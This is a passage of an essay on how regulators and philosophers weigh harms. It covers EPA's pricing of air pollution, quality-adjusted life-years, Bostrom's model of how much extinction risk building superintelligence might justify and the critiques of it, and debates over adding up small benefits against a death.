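The agency also plans to investigate whether to separate health effects in air that already meets the national standards from those in dirtier air. The limit for fine particles is an annual average of 9 micrograms per cubic metre. *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to that limit in mid-2026. If EPA ended up counting only the benefits above the limit, it would assign no value to cleaning a county's air from 8 micrograms to 7. But the agency has long treated fine particles as a pollutant with no safe threshold, and uncertainty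 about harm at low levels doesn't make zero the best estimate of that value.

### Comparing one pollutant with another

In March 2026 the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups asked EPA to reconsider the rule. They argue that the agency dropped a decades-old practice without letting the public comment. They also cite EPA's own guidelines, under which analysts should handle uncertainty by presenting the most plausible values and testing the main assumptions.

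The petitioners' best argument concerns ammonia, which EPA said could escape from catalytic reduction systems, giving this as one reason not to require them more widely. By the petitioners' figures, the final rule would result in 178 fewer tons of ammonia in 2032 than the proposal, but 2,363 more tons of NOx. Nobody can tell from the tons alone whether that means less harm overall, because a ton of ammonia does more harm than a ton of NOx.

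EPA's 2024 values give the damage per ton of each pollutant in dollars. The lower estimates for 2030 are about $95,000 for ammonia and $26,000 for NOx, in 2019 dollars. At those values, avoiding the ammonia prevents about $17 million of damage, and the extra NOx causes about $62 million. With the higher estimates, the figures are $35 million and $268 million. Even if the values per ton are badly wrong, a decision that trades one pollutant for another needs a way to compare their harm. Deaths would work as well as dollars for the common unit, but tons wouldn't, because a ton of one pollutant does more damage than a ton of the other.

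The pulmonologist Mary Rice also expresses concern about the consequences for people's health in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). Economists outside the agency have continued to publish prices. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air-pollution damage from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, in addition to climate damage.

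### Does an unpriced harm count as zero?

An effect left out of a sum counts as zero, as in the two-site example. When EPA estimated the damage from carbon dioxide in 2024, its models couldn't include every effect of climate change, and the agency noted that this implicitly gave the missing effects a value of zero.

Officials can consider more than the dollar total, however. The 2026 analysis describes asthma, bronchitis and early death in words, and officials may take such descriptions seriously. Sometimes the law requires them to protect health without weighing it against money. The Clean Air Act doesn't allow cost-benefit analysis to determine the national air-quality standards, so an unpriced harm can matter a great deal in setting these standards, which work as a cap on harm.

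Turbines fall under a different part of the Act, which requires EPA to consider costs. By rejecting the 2024 proposal, the agency acted as if the net health and climate benefits, estimated at either $107 million or $505 million, were worth less than the $166 million cost. Officials could have defended the decision by arguing that the lower estimate was more credible. Because they didn't, nobody outside the agency can tell whether they believed that or whether the health benefits had no influence on the decision. The law requires the best system of reducing emissions rather than the highest net benefit, but choosing that system still depends on how officials weigh cost against health.

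Publishing a dollar estimate also lets critics recalculate it, which they couldn't do if an agency only described health effects such as asthma in words. When EPA scrapped emission standards for vehicles, it projected a net benefit in dollars. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports an analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion (unrelated to the turbine rule's $670 million).

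Pricing has a similar weakness, because an incomplete price can pass for a complete one. The health prices in the scheduling test cover deaths but not asthma, so a formula that seems to include health gives asthma no weight. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman emphasise this problem in *Priceless* (2004). In a 2005 article with Rachel Massey, they argued that a cost-benefit analysis in the early 1970s would have rejected removing lead from petrol, because nobody could yet put a figure on most of the harm to children. Defenders of the method reply that EPA used a cost-benefit analysis in 1985 to justify cutting the remaining lead by about 90%. Both sides are right about the history, since the method gave a good answer once the research existed, but children were breathing lead while that research was being done.

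### Whose money sets the price?

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose the residents of a rich town would pay $200 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and those of a poor town only $50 because they need the money for rent. The VSL is then $20 million in the rich town and $5 million in the poor one. A scheduler that used these local figures would accept three deaths in the poor town to avoid one in the rich town. A 1991 World Bank memo signed by the bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, used such reasoning to recommend sending toxic waste to the countries with the lowest wages. Summers later said the passage was ironic.

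US agencies avoid this result by using one figure for everybody. EPA follows its scientific advisers in adjusting the VSL as the country's income grows, but not for differences in income between people. Using a single figure departs from willingness to pay, because it replaces the amount each town's residents would give up with an average. The justification is moral, that a regulator should protect rich and poor alike.

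Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, questions whether this always helps poor people. Suppose the government makes the poor town install a water filter that costs every resident $100 and removes the risk they would pay only $50 to avoid. The residents each lose $50 by their own valuation, and would have preferred help with the rent. In *Valuing Life* (2014), Sunstein concludes that regulators should in principle follow people's own valuations, at least where those who gain from the protection also pay for it.

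That condition rarely holds for pollution from data centres. Families in West Virginia breathe the polluted air, while technology companies and their customers pay for cleaner electricity or for moving computing jobs elsewhere. Sunstein accepts that the argument is weaker in such cases, because poor people can gain from a rule that others pay for. They might prefer cash to cleaner air, but nobody is offering them cash. There is therefore little reason for a scheduler to use a lower VSL for poorer counties.

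### Risk without consent

Most of the figures behind the VSL come from workers. A roofer who takes a dangerous job gets a higher wage for it and can, at least in theory, turn it down, while people downwind of a power station get no compensation and have no say. EPA acknowledges that risks at work are generally more voluntary than risks from pollution, and may be easier for people to control. Research suggests that these differences affect how much people value safety, but the size and even the direction of the effect are unsettled.

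The dollar value also depends on which question economists ask. Asking what people would pay to avoid pollution assumes that polluters are entitled to pollute unless others pay them not to. Economists could instead ask how much compensation people would demand to accept polluted air. The answers are usually higher, and some people refuse any sum. Heinzerling has also objected to calling victims "statistical", because the resident who dies is as real as any other victim, even if nobody knows beforehand who it will be.

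However, requiring consent from everyone at risk would go too far. Generating electricity for a hospital also pollutes somebody's air, and one person's refusal would cut off the hospital's power. If society allows any risk without unanimous consent, it needs some way to decide how much to allow.

The lack of consent is a much better argument for compensation. As the EPA explains, a policy passes a cost-benefit test if the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Technology companies could afford to cover the estimated health costs of data centres, which are roughly $330 a year per household in the worst-affected county. The payment wouldn't bring back anyone who died, but it would stop the companies from keeping the whole gain while others bore the risk.

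### Should wages decide what safety is worth?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the whole procedure. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value different things in different ways, and that their market choices don't reveal what they think public policy should protect. A father who takes a dangerous job to support his children is meeting an obligation to them. He hasn't decided that his life is worth $10 million, and he may have had no safer job to choose. Anderson wants citizens to settle questions of safety through debate, rather than have economists infer the answers from wages.

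The Center for Progressive Reform's *As the VSL Turns* similarly complains that the VSL lets EPA avoid the messy task of deciding for itself how much protection is worth. A standard figure can make that moral decision look technical.

Kip Viscusi, an economist who contributed to five of the 26 estimates behind EPA's figure, defends the VSL by comparing it with the measure it replaced. In the early 1980s, the US workplace safety agency proposed requiring employers to label dangerous chemicals. It valued each death at the victim's lost earnings, and White House officials rejected the rule because its costs seemed to exceed its benefits. Viscusi recalculated the benefits using the VSL, which was roughly ten times higher, and the rule went ahead. In *Pricing Lives* (2018), he argues that companies also often undervalue safety and would protect people better if they used the government's figure.

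The case shows that pricing doesn't always favour industry. But it doesn't meet Anderson's objection, because the price, though high, still comes from wage studies. Analysts need some exchange rate, but that doesn't mean wages should determine it. Citizens or their representatives could debate the figure and choose, say, $20 million, which analysts could use in the same formulas.

Such a debate would make little difference to the scheduling test. A higher VSL could hardly improve on the plan that counts electricity and health at the present VSL, which already comes within $2 million of the lowest possible health cost. The debate would matter more for the turbine proposal, which failed by $59 million on EPA's lower estimate but would have passed if the agency had valued damage to health about 50% more highly.

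## Life-years as the common unit: how much risk AI development may impose

The VSL puts the same price on a death at 9 as on a death at 90. Analysts who want to measure how much life people lose count life-years instead, and health services have allocated money this way for decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this method to consider how much risk would be worth taking to build AI far more capable than any human, if it could cure ageing but might also kill everyone.

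### Quality-adjusted life-years

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so ten years at 0.7 are worth 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. States that people consider worse than death can have negative scores.

To obtain the scores, researchers first describe states of health in a standard way, often with the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Interviewers then ask members of the public to compare these states with full health. In a time trade-off, a person might say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with severe back pain. If the answer is eight, the state scores 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person says what is the highest risk of immediate death they would accept for a complete cure. If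 the answer is 20%, the state again scores 0.8. The two methods often disagree, partly because answers to the gamble also depend on how much people dislike risking death. Sen similarly objected that Harsanyi's utilities reflect people's attitudes to risk.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a new treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it produces. Suppose a drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the usual treatment and raises quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for three years. The drug produces 0.6 extra QALYs per patient, at £20,000 each. NICE normally recommends treatments that cost less than about £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 for about two decades, until Britain agreed to raise it in a December 2025 deal with the United States on medicine prices.

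The threshold also affects patients who never take the new drug, because the money comes from a limited budget. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service could produce a QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, funding a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY means other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one the drug provides.

### The disability objection

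Suppose two people will die without treatment, and treatment would give either of them ten more years. One has a disability and a quality score of 0.7, and the other has a score of 1. Treating the first produces 7 QALYs, and treating the second produces 10. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone who has already had the misfortune of a disability then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment. Partly for this reason, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the US health programme for older people, from using cost per QALY as a cut-off for coverage.

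Defenders reply that the score describes a state of health, not the worth of the person, and that NICE compares treatments rather than individual patients. This only partly answers the objection, because a drug that extends the lives of people with a disabling condition still produces fewer QALYs than an equally effective drug for people who are otherwise healthy.

A better reply is that dropping the quality score would hurt disabled people too. If a year with paralysis counts as 1, a treatment that reverses paralysis counts as no benefit. One compromise is to count every added year of life as a full year and use quality scores only for improvements in health. But then a drug that adds a year of severe pain counts for as much as one that adds a year in good health, even if the patient would much prefer the second.

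Part of the problem is that the scores depend on who supplies them. People who imagine a disability tend to rate it as worse than people who live with it do. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That implies a score of at least 11/12, or about 0.92, for their current health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

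### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. But launching also has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, so it raises life expectancy only if

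(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, the average is 140 years, more than three times the 40.

The general version uses QALYs. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. People can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ QALYs without a launch and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with one. Launching is therefore better if

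*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97% to almost 99%. If quality of life stays the same and medicine adds only 20 years, so that people live for another 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

The calculation has the form of a standard gamble, with ordinary human mortality as the illness and superintelligence as the cure. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe.

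The limit is based on average life expectancy, though, so it ignores how the gains are distributed. Suppose only a tenth of humanity gets the new medicine. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit is still 77%, but nine people in ten would take that risk for no gain. The model also assumes that death is the worst outcome. Some readers objected that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years at a quality score of −0.5, the limit would fall from 97% to 65%.

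### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds safety research, which lowers the risk over time. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in this model about 2.5% of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting a year deprives about 2% of people of their chance of a very long life. At a risk of 20%, the benefit and harm of waiting are almost equal.

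More exactly, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). The table applies this formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
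| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one gives 31. A reader who reran the model reported the misprint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.)

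The launch risks in the second column depend on how fast research progresses, so they aren't safety standards. If research makes little progress, launching at a 69% risk of extinction is optimal in the model because waiting achieves so little. If research is fast, it is optimal to wait until the risk is 1%.

Further assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months. Discounting future years at 3% a year raises it to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries then count for much less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best. If, in addition, each extra QALY is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years.

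Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before the AI exists from any pause between its creation and wide deployment. Until the AI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can test the real one and use its help, so Bostrom expects a short burst of rapid progress on safety, followed by diminishing returns. In many scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Safety tests improve this plan because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. If anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, the best pause would be longer, since fewer people would die waiting. The case for developing quickly and then pausing depends heavily on the expected burst of progress, which Bostrom supports with reasons but no measurements.

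### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the first?

The 97% limit depends on valuing every year of life equally, which makes 1,400 years 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them immediately on tails, though someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent.

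Suppose instead that the value of a life grows with the square root of its length. Launching is then better if

(1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40

The square roots are about 37.4 and 6.3, so a life 35 times as long is now only about six times as good. The limit on acceptable risk is still high, at 1 − 6.3/37.4, or about 83%.

Bostrom's main estimate, which comes from health economics, is less cautious than the square root. It raises length to the power of 0.74, which on its own would put the limit at 93%. According to this estimate, people would accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, but many would probably refuse. It is also unclear whether a curve fitted to choices about ordinary lifespans describes choices about centuries.

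A ceiling on the value of a life lowers the limit on acceptable risk much more. If no life, however long, could be more than twice as good as another 40 years, the limit could not exceed 50%.

### A planner who would accept 0.28%

A ceiling of this kind largely explains why Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a far lower limit. (The term "p(doom)" means the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. At 3% discounting and a level of risk aversion that they consider realistic, the planner should go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction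 is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion give 0.28%.)

Both papers calculate the limit by dividing the value of the future without AI by its value if AI goes well, then subtracting that ratio from 1. The ratio is 3% in Bostrom's simplest model and 99.7% for the planner.

One reason is that the planner has more to lose. In Bostrom's model, nearly everyone counted will die within a century unless AI prevents it. The planner also counts later generations, so a good future continues indefinitely even without AI.

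The planner also has less to gain, because in the main model AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. Growiec and Prettner measure the welfare that people get from consumption as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and θ is risk aversion. With θ at 1.5, this becomes 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*), which never reaches 2. Their results fit a starting value of about 47,000 for *C*. At that level people already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so even limitless wealth could add only about half a percent.

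The limit depends heavily on the starting value, which implies that people could survive on 1/47,000 of what they consume today. That is hard to believe. If they instead consumed 47 times the minimum, the same formulas would give a limit of about 9%.

| What AI offers if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years instead of 40 (Bostrom) | 97% |
| The same, valued by the square root of length | 83% |
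| The same, with years counted equally but discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 60 more years instead of 40, no discounting | 33% |
| 30% growth, θ = 1 (Growiec and Prettner) | 45% |
| 30% growth, θ = 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 30% growth, θ = 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, and rapid growth can justify a large risk of extinction. At θ = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the total welfare from 30% growth is infinite even after discounting.

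Because of discounting, a planner with θ = 1.5, who seems extremely cautious, would still accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss that far away counts for about 0.28% of the same loss today.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk, with θ set to 1. To avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5%, assuming 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate. Growth at that rate would make up the loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds.

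They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The gap is so large that most changes to the assumptions wouldn't close it. But the calculation gives the value of removing a risk completely, and doesn't show how much risk another billion dollars would remove.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the planner would accept more risk if AI also reduced mortality, but they reply that AI is probably a far greater threat to humanity's survival than the other dangers it might remove. Their reply concerns extinction, whereas Bostrom's argument rests on the 170,000 people who die every day even when humanity is safe from extinction.

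### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier papers emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. One critic answered that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. If people in 1400 had found an elixir with Bostrom's odds, by the same calculation they should have drunk it, even though doing so would probably have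 prevented everyone since from being born.

Giving future people even a little weight changes the results considerably. A reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. The risk of extinction at launch is then about 6% instead of 19%. Although the average loss is only 10%, about a quarter of the people alive at the start die before the launch and get none of the extra years it could bring.

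### What people want besides more years

People also care about things other than the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström suspects that hardly anyone, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A defender could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that paternalism, and rejects it when it risks killing everyone.

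Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he says belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

It is unclear how strong that wish is. One participant in the discussion cited a survey in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, didn't judge human extinction uniquely bad. Another noted that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Neither observation shows how much of their own lives people would give up to keep humanity going, and the best launch date depends on that.

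### Is 97% meant as an acceptable risk?

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic calculated that, on that reading, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but for anyone who cares about the future of humanity, it is better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because some people are sure to survive.

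Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch increases life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He said the model leaves out much that matters and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

Bostrom's paper also states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as just the results of a calculation. The charge of bad faith seems unfair, since philosophers often explore views they don't hold. But the paper's abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which readers could reasonably take as advice.

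### Who has to agree?

Surgeons need their patients' consent, so the comparison with surgery raises the question of who could consent on behalf of eight billion people. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

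Bostrom replies that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who ought to make it, just as it can inform a patient. He also expects the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle an AI company to act on the result.

In the simplest model, a launch with a 50% risk raises a 20-year-old's average remaining life from 60 years to 700. It improves everyone's prospects, and by Harsanyi's premise an option that is better for everyone is better overall. Even if people would consent once they understood the odds, that would not justify imposing the launch on those who refuse, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would lengthen her life. People's interests also differ when the launch date can be chosen. Bostrom points out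 that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Refusing to launch also harms people. A man of 85 who would gladly take the risk may die because others refuse to take it. This harm is serious, but it doesn't entitle him to impose the risk on them. A dying patient may choose a dangerous operation for himself, but not one that would kill everyone else in the hospital if it failed.

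The majority that Häggström asks for wouldn't be consent in the surgeon's sense either. If 70% of the world voted to launch, about 2.5 billion people would face a risk they had rejected or had never been asked about, and more than a quarter of humanity is too young to vote. The authority a vote provides would be closer to a government's authority to permit power stations that pollute people's air. But a power company can compensate the people it harms, and voters can change the policy if it turns out badly. Neither is possible after extinction, which is a reason to demand much more than a bare majority.

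Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide how much risk to accept, and that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks. In their model, lowering the planner's risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.28% to 45%.

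## Small benefits to many against a death

Anyone who counts life-years treats a year the same whether one person loses all of it or about 32 million people lose a second each. Benefits that hardly matter to anyone who receives them can therefore outweigh a death, if there are enough of them. Many critics think this is reason enough not to add up welfare across people.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and its maker runs a safety check that delays one answer to each of them. The users together wait 31.7 years if the delay is one second, and 63.4 years if it is two. The check prevents one death, which would have taken 40 years from the victim's life. An optimiser that minimises the total number of years lost will keep the check if the delay is one second but remove it if the delay is two, because removing it then saves 63.4 years of waiting and loses only 40 years of life.

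People have argued this way before, at least half in jest. The website MacTrast retells a story in which Steve Jobs urges Apple's engineers to make a computer start faster, telling them that saving five million users ten seconds a day is worth a dozen lives. The saving comes to about 580 years of waiting each year, roughly the time lost when 14 people die 40 years early.

The reasoning has three premises:

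1. Benefits to different people add up.
2. Each small benefit has some positive value, which doesn't shrink as more people benefit.
3. A death is only finitely bad.

It follows that some number of small benefits outweighs a death. In the chatbot example, this takes about 631 million people each saving two seconds. A weighted sum with fixed exchange rates builds in all three premises.

Users are still alive while they wait, so a second of waiting can't be as bad as a second of lost life. But this only raises the delay above which removing the check in the example is worthwhile. If waiting is a tenth as bad, that threshold is about 13 seconds instead of 1.3.

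Another complaint is that two seconds are worth nothing, because nobody can do anything with them. A puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn shows why this is hard to defend. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes electric current through him. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up, but at 1,000 he is in agony. Norcross (1997) points out in *Comparing Harms* that the man isn't screaming at 0. If no single step made any difference, he wouldn't be screaming at 1,000 either, so some steps must matter even if he can't tell which. Likewise, a user who waits two seconds a hundred times a day loses 20 hours a year, which would be impossible if no single wait were a loss.

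The value of a benefit could instead shrink as more people receive it. If each extra person's benefit counted half as much as the one before, the total could never reach twice the value of the first benefit. But then curing the hundredth person's headache would count for almost nothing, though it hurts just as much as the first person's.

Premise 3 is no easier to deny. If a death were infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing one would be infinitely bad, and nobody could justify driving to the shops. Most of the philosophical dispute is therefore about premise 1.

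### Complaints taken one at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a worker, Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones means turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting until it ends won't make the injury worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

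Interrupting the broadcast would make a hundred million viewers miss about 2,850 years of football in total, but it would spare Jones an hour of agony. On Scanlon's view, we have to be able to justify what we do to each person separately, so we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's complaint individually, not with their total. No viewer can say that missing 15 minutes of a match is as bad as an hour of electric shocks.

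Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, suspects that some members of Harvard's philosophy department would act at once, but doubts that Scanlon's example reflects commonly held moral convictions.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, goes further and denies that suffering adds up across people. A million people's mild headaches don't give anyone a migraine. Similarly, the chatbot's users gain 63 years between them, but no user gains more than two seconds, while the victim alone loses 40 years.

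Totals can still matter. A doctor who cures two people's migraines does more good than a doctor who cures one person's, even though neither patient had both migraines. Taurek's reasoning leads him to reject even this kind of counting when lives are at stake. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, describes Taurek's best-known case, in which David needs all of a drug to survive and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance of survival.

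Sanders explains that the same reasoning applies to a choice between one person and ten billion. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that Taurek's position is weaker than a rule that everyone must get an equal chance. Even so, if numbers don't matter, a city has no reason to put its ambulance station where it saves ten lives instead of eight. Few people would accept this to avoid the conclusion about headaches.

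### Counting only claims of similar strength

Several philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Scanlon himself, let weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. This position is known as limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which works as follows:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more they stand to gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
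2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and set aside any that is too weak by comparison.
3. Add up the remaining claims, weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

The procedure needs a test for which claims are "too weak". In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) bases the test on what people may do for themselves. A man may spend his own money on preventing his own paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. On this test, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh preventing a death, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

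Two-second delays fail this test, because it is wrong to let a stranger die to get an answer two seconds sooner. The 20 hours a year that a heavy user loses would probably fail it too, since most people think they should give up a weekend to save a life.

Voorhoeve cites a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% said that some number of paraplegias would outweigh a young adult's death but no number of headaches would. Another 31% said that no number of either would. Only 4% said that enough of either would, which is the answer a simple sum implies. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative, and people interested in the problem were probably more likely to respond.

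In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis, and there was a public outcry. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that health services everywhere treat minor ailments while other patients die, and hardly anyone protests.

Voorhoeve answers first that some minor ailments turn into serious ones, and second that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a service that treats minor ailments, in which case the extra money wouldn't otherwise have saved lives. In Oregon, most of the money came from people who didn't use Medicaid, so covering dental treatment was unlikely to raise more. The second answer is a conjecture about taxpayers, but it explains why people might object to Oregon's list and not to a doctor who treats colds.

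### From headaches to deaths in small steps

Norcross argues that anyone who allows some aggregation of harms must accept that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. The argument starts from the claim that mild headaches for a great many people are worse than a mild ankle sprain for one. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and the same reasoning applies to increasingly serious injuries, up to mutilation. Enough mutilations are worse than one death. The conclusion follows if "worse than" is transitive. In a shorter version, ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, which are worse than a death.

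Someone who rejects the conclusion could deny one of the steps, but would then have to accept that some harm is so bad that a single case of it is worse than any number of cases of the next-worst harm. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone seriously believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone alive.

Giving up transitivity also creates a problem. Norcross imagines a driver who can send a runaway tram down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every option is worse than one of the others.

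Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, holds that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. Even if enough cases of each harm outweigh one case of a slightly worse harm, a chain of increasingly severe harms might never reach death, because the steps could keep getting smaller, as when someone keeps halving the distance to a wall. In practice, though, half a dozen familiar injuries seem enough to complete the chain.

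### When a third option appears

Defenders of limited aggregation can accept every step in Norcross's chain and still refuse to let anyone die for the sake of headaches. The result is that their choices run in a circle. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, gives an example with three options:

- A saves one person from an early death.
- B saves 100 people from serious injury.
- C saves a million people from headaches.

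Suppose a health service can prevent one death (A), many serious injuries (B) or an even larger number of headaches (C). If serious injuries are close enough in strength to death, and headaches to serious injuries, then B beats A and C beats B. But headaches are too weak to count against a death, so A beats C. A health service that compared the options in pairs could pay a fee to switch from A to B, another to switch to C, and a third to return to A, like the professor in Gustafsson's money pump.

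Voorhoeve avoids the circle by comparing every claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. The headaches then don't count, because a life is at stake, and B wins. If A weren't available, C would win. Critics find this perplexing, because a service choosing between B and C would have to find out whether it could save the life, even though it wouldn't save it in either case.

Voorhoeve answers with a story about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because it is a large sacrifice. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised to return the same favour. You can't break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you can break it to house the asylum seeker. So once the friend asks, you can't go on living alone, even if the friend never gets the room. In the same way, the presence of a person facing death can rule out relieving the headaches, even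 if someone else is saved.

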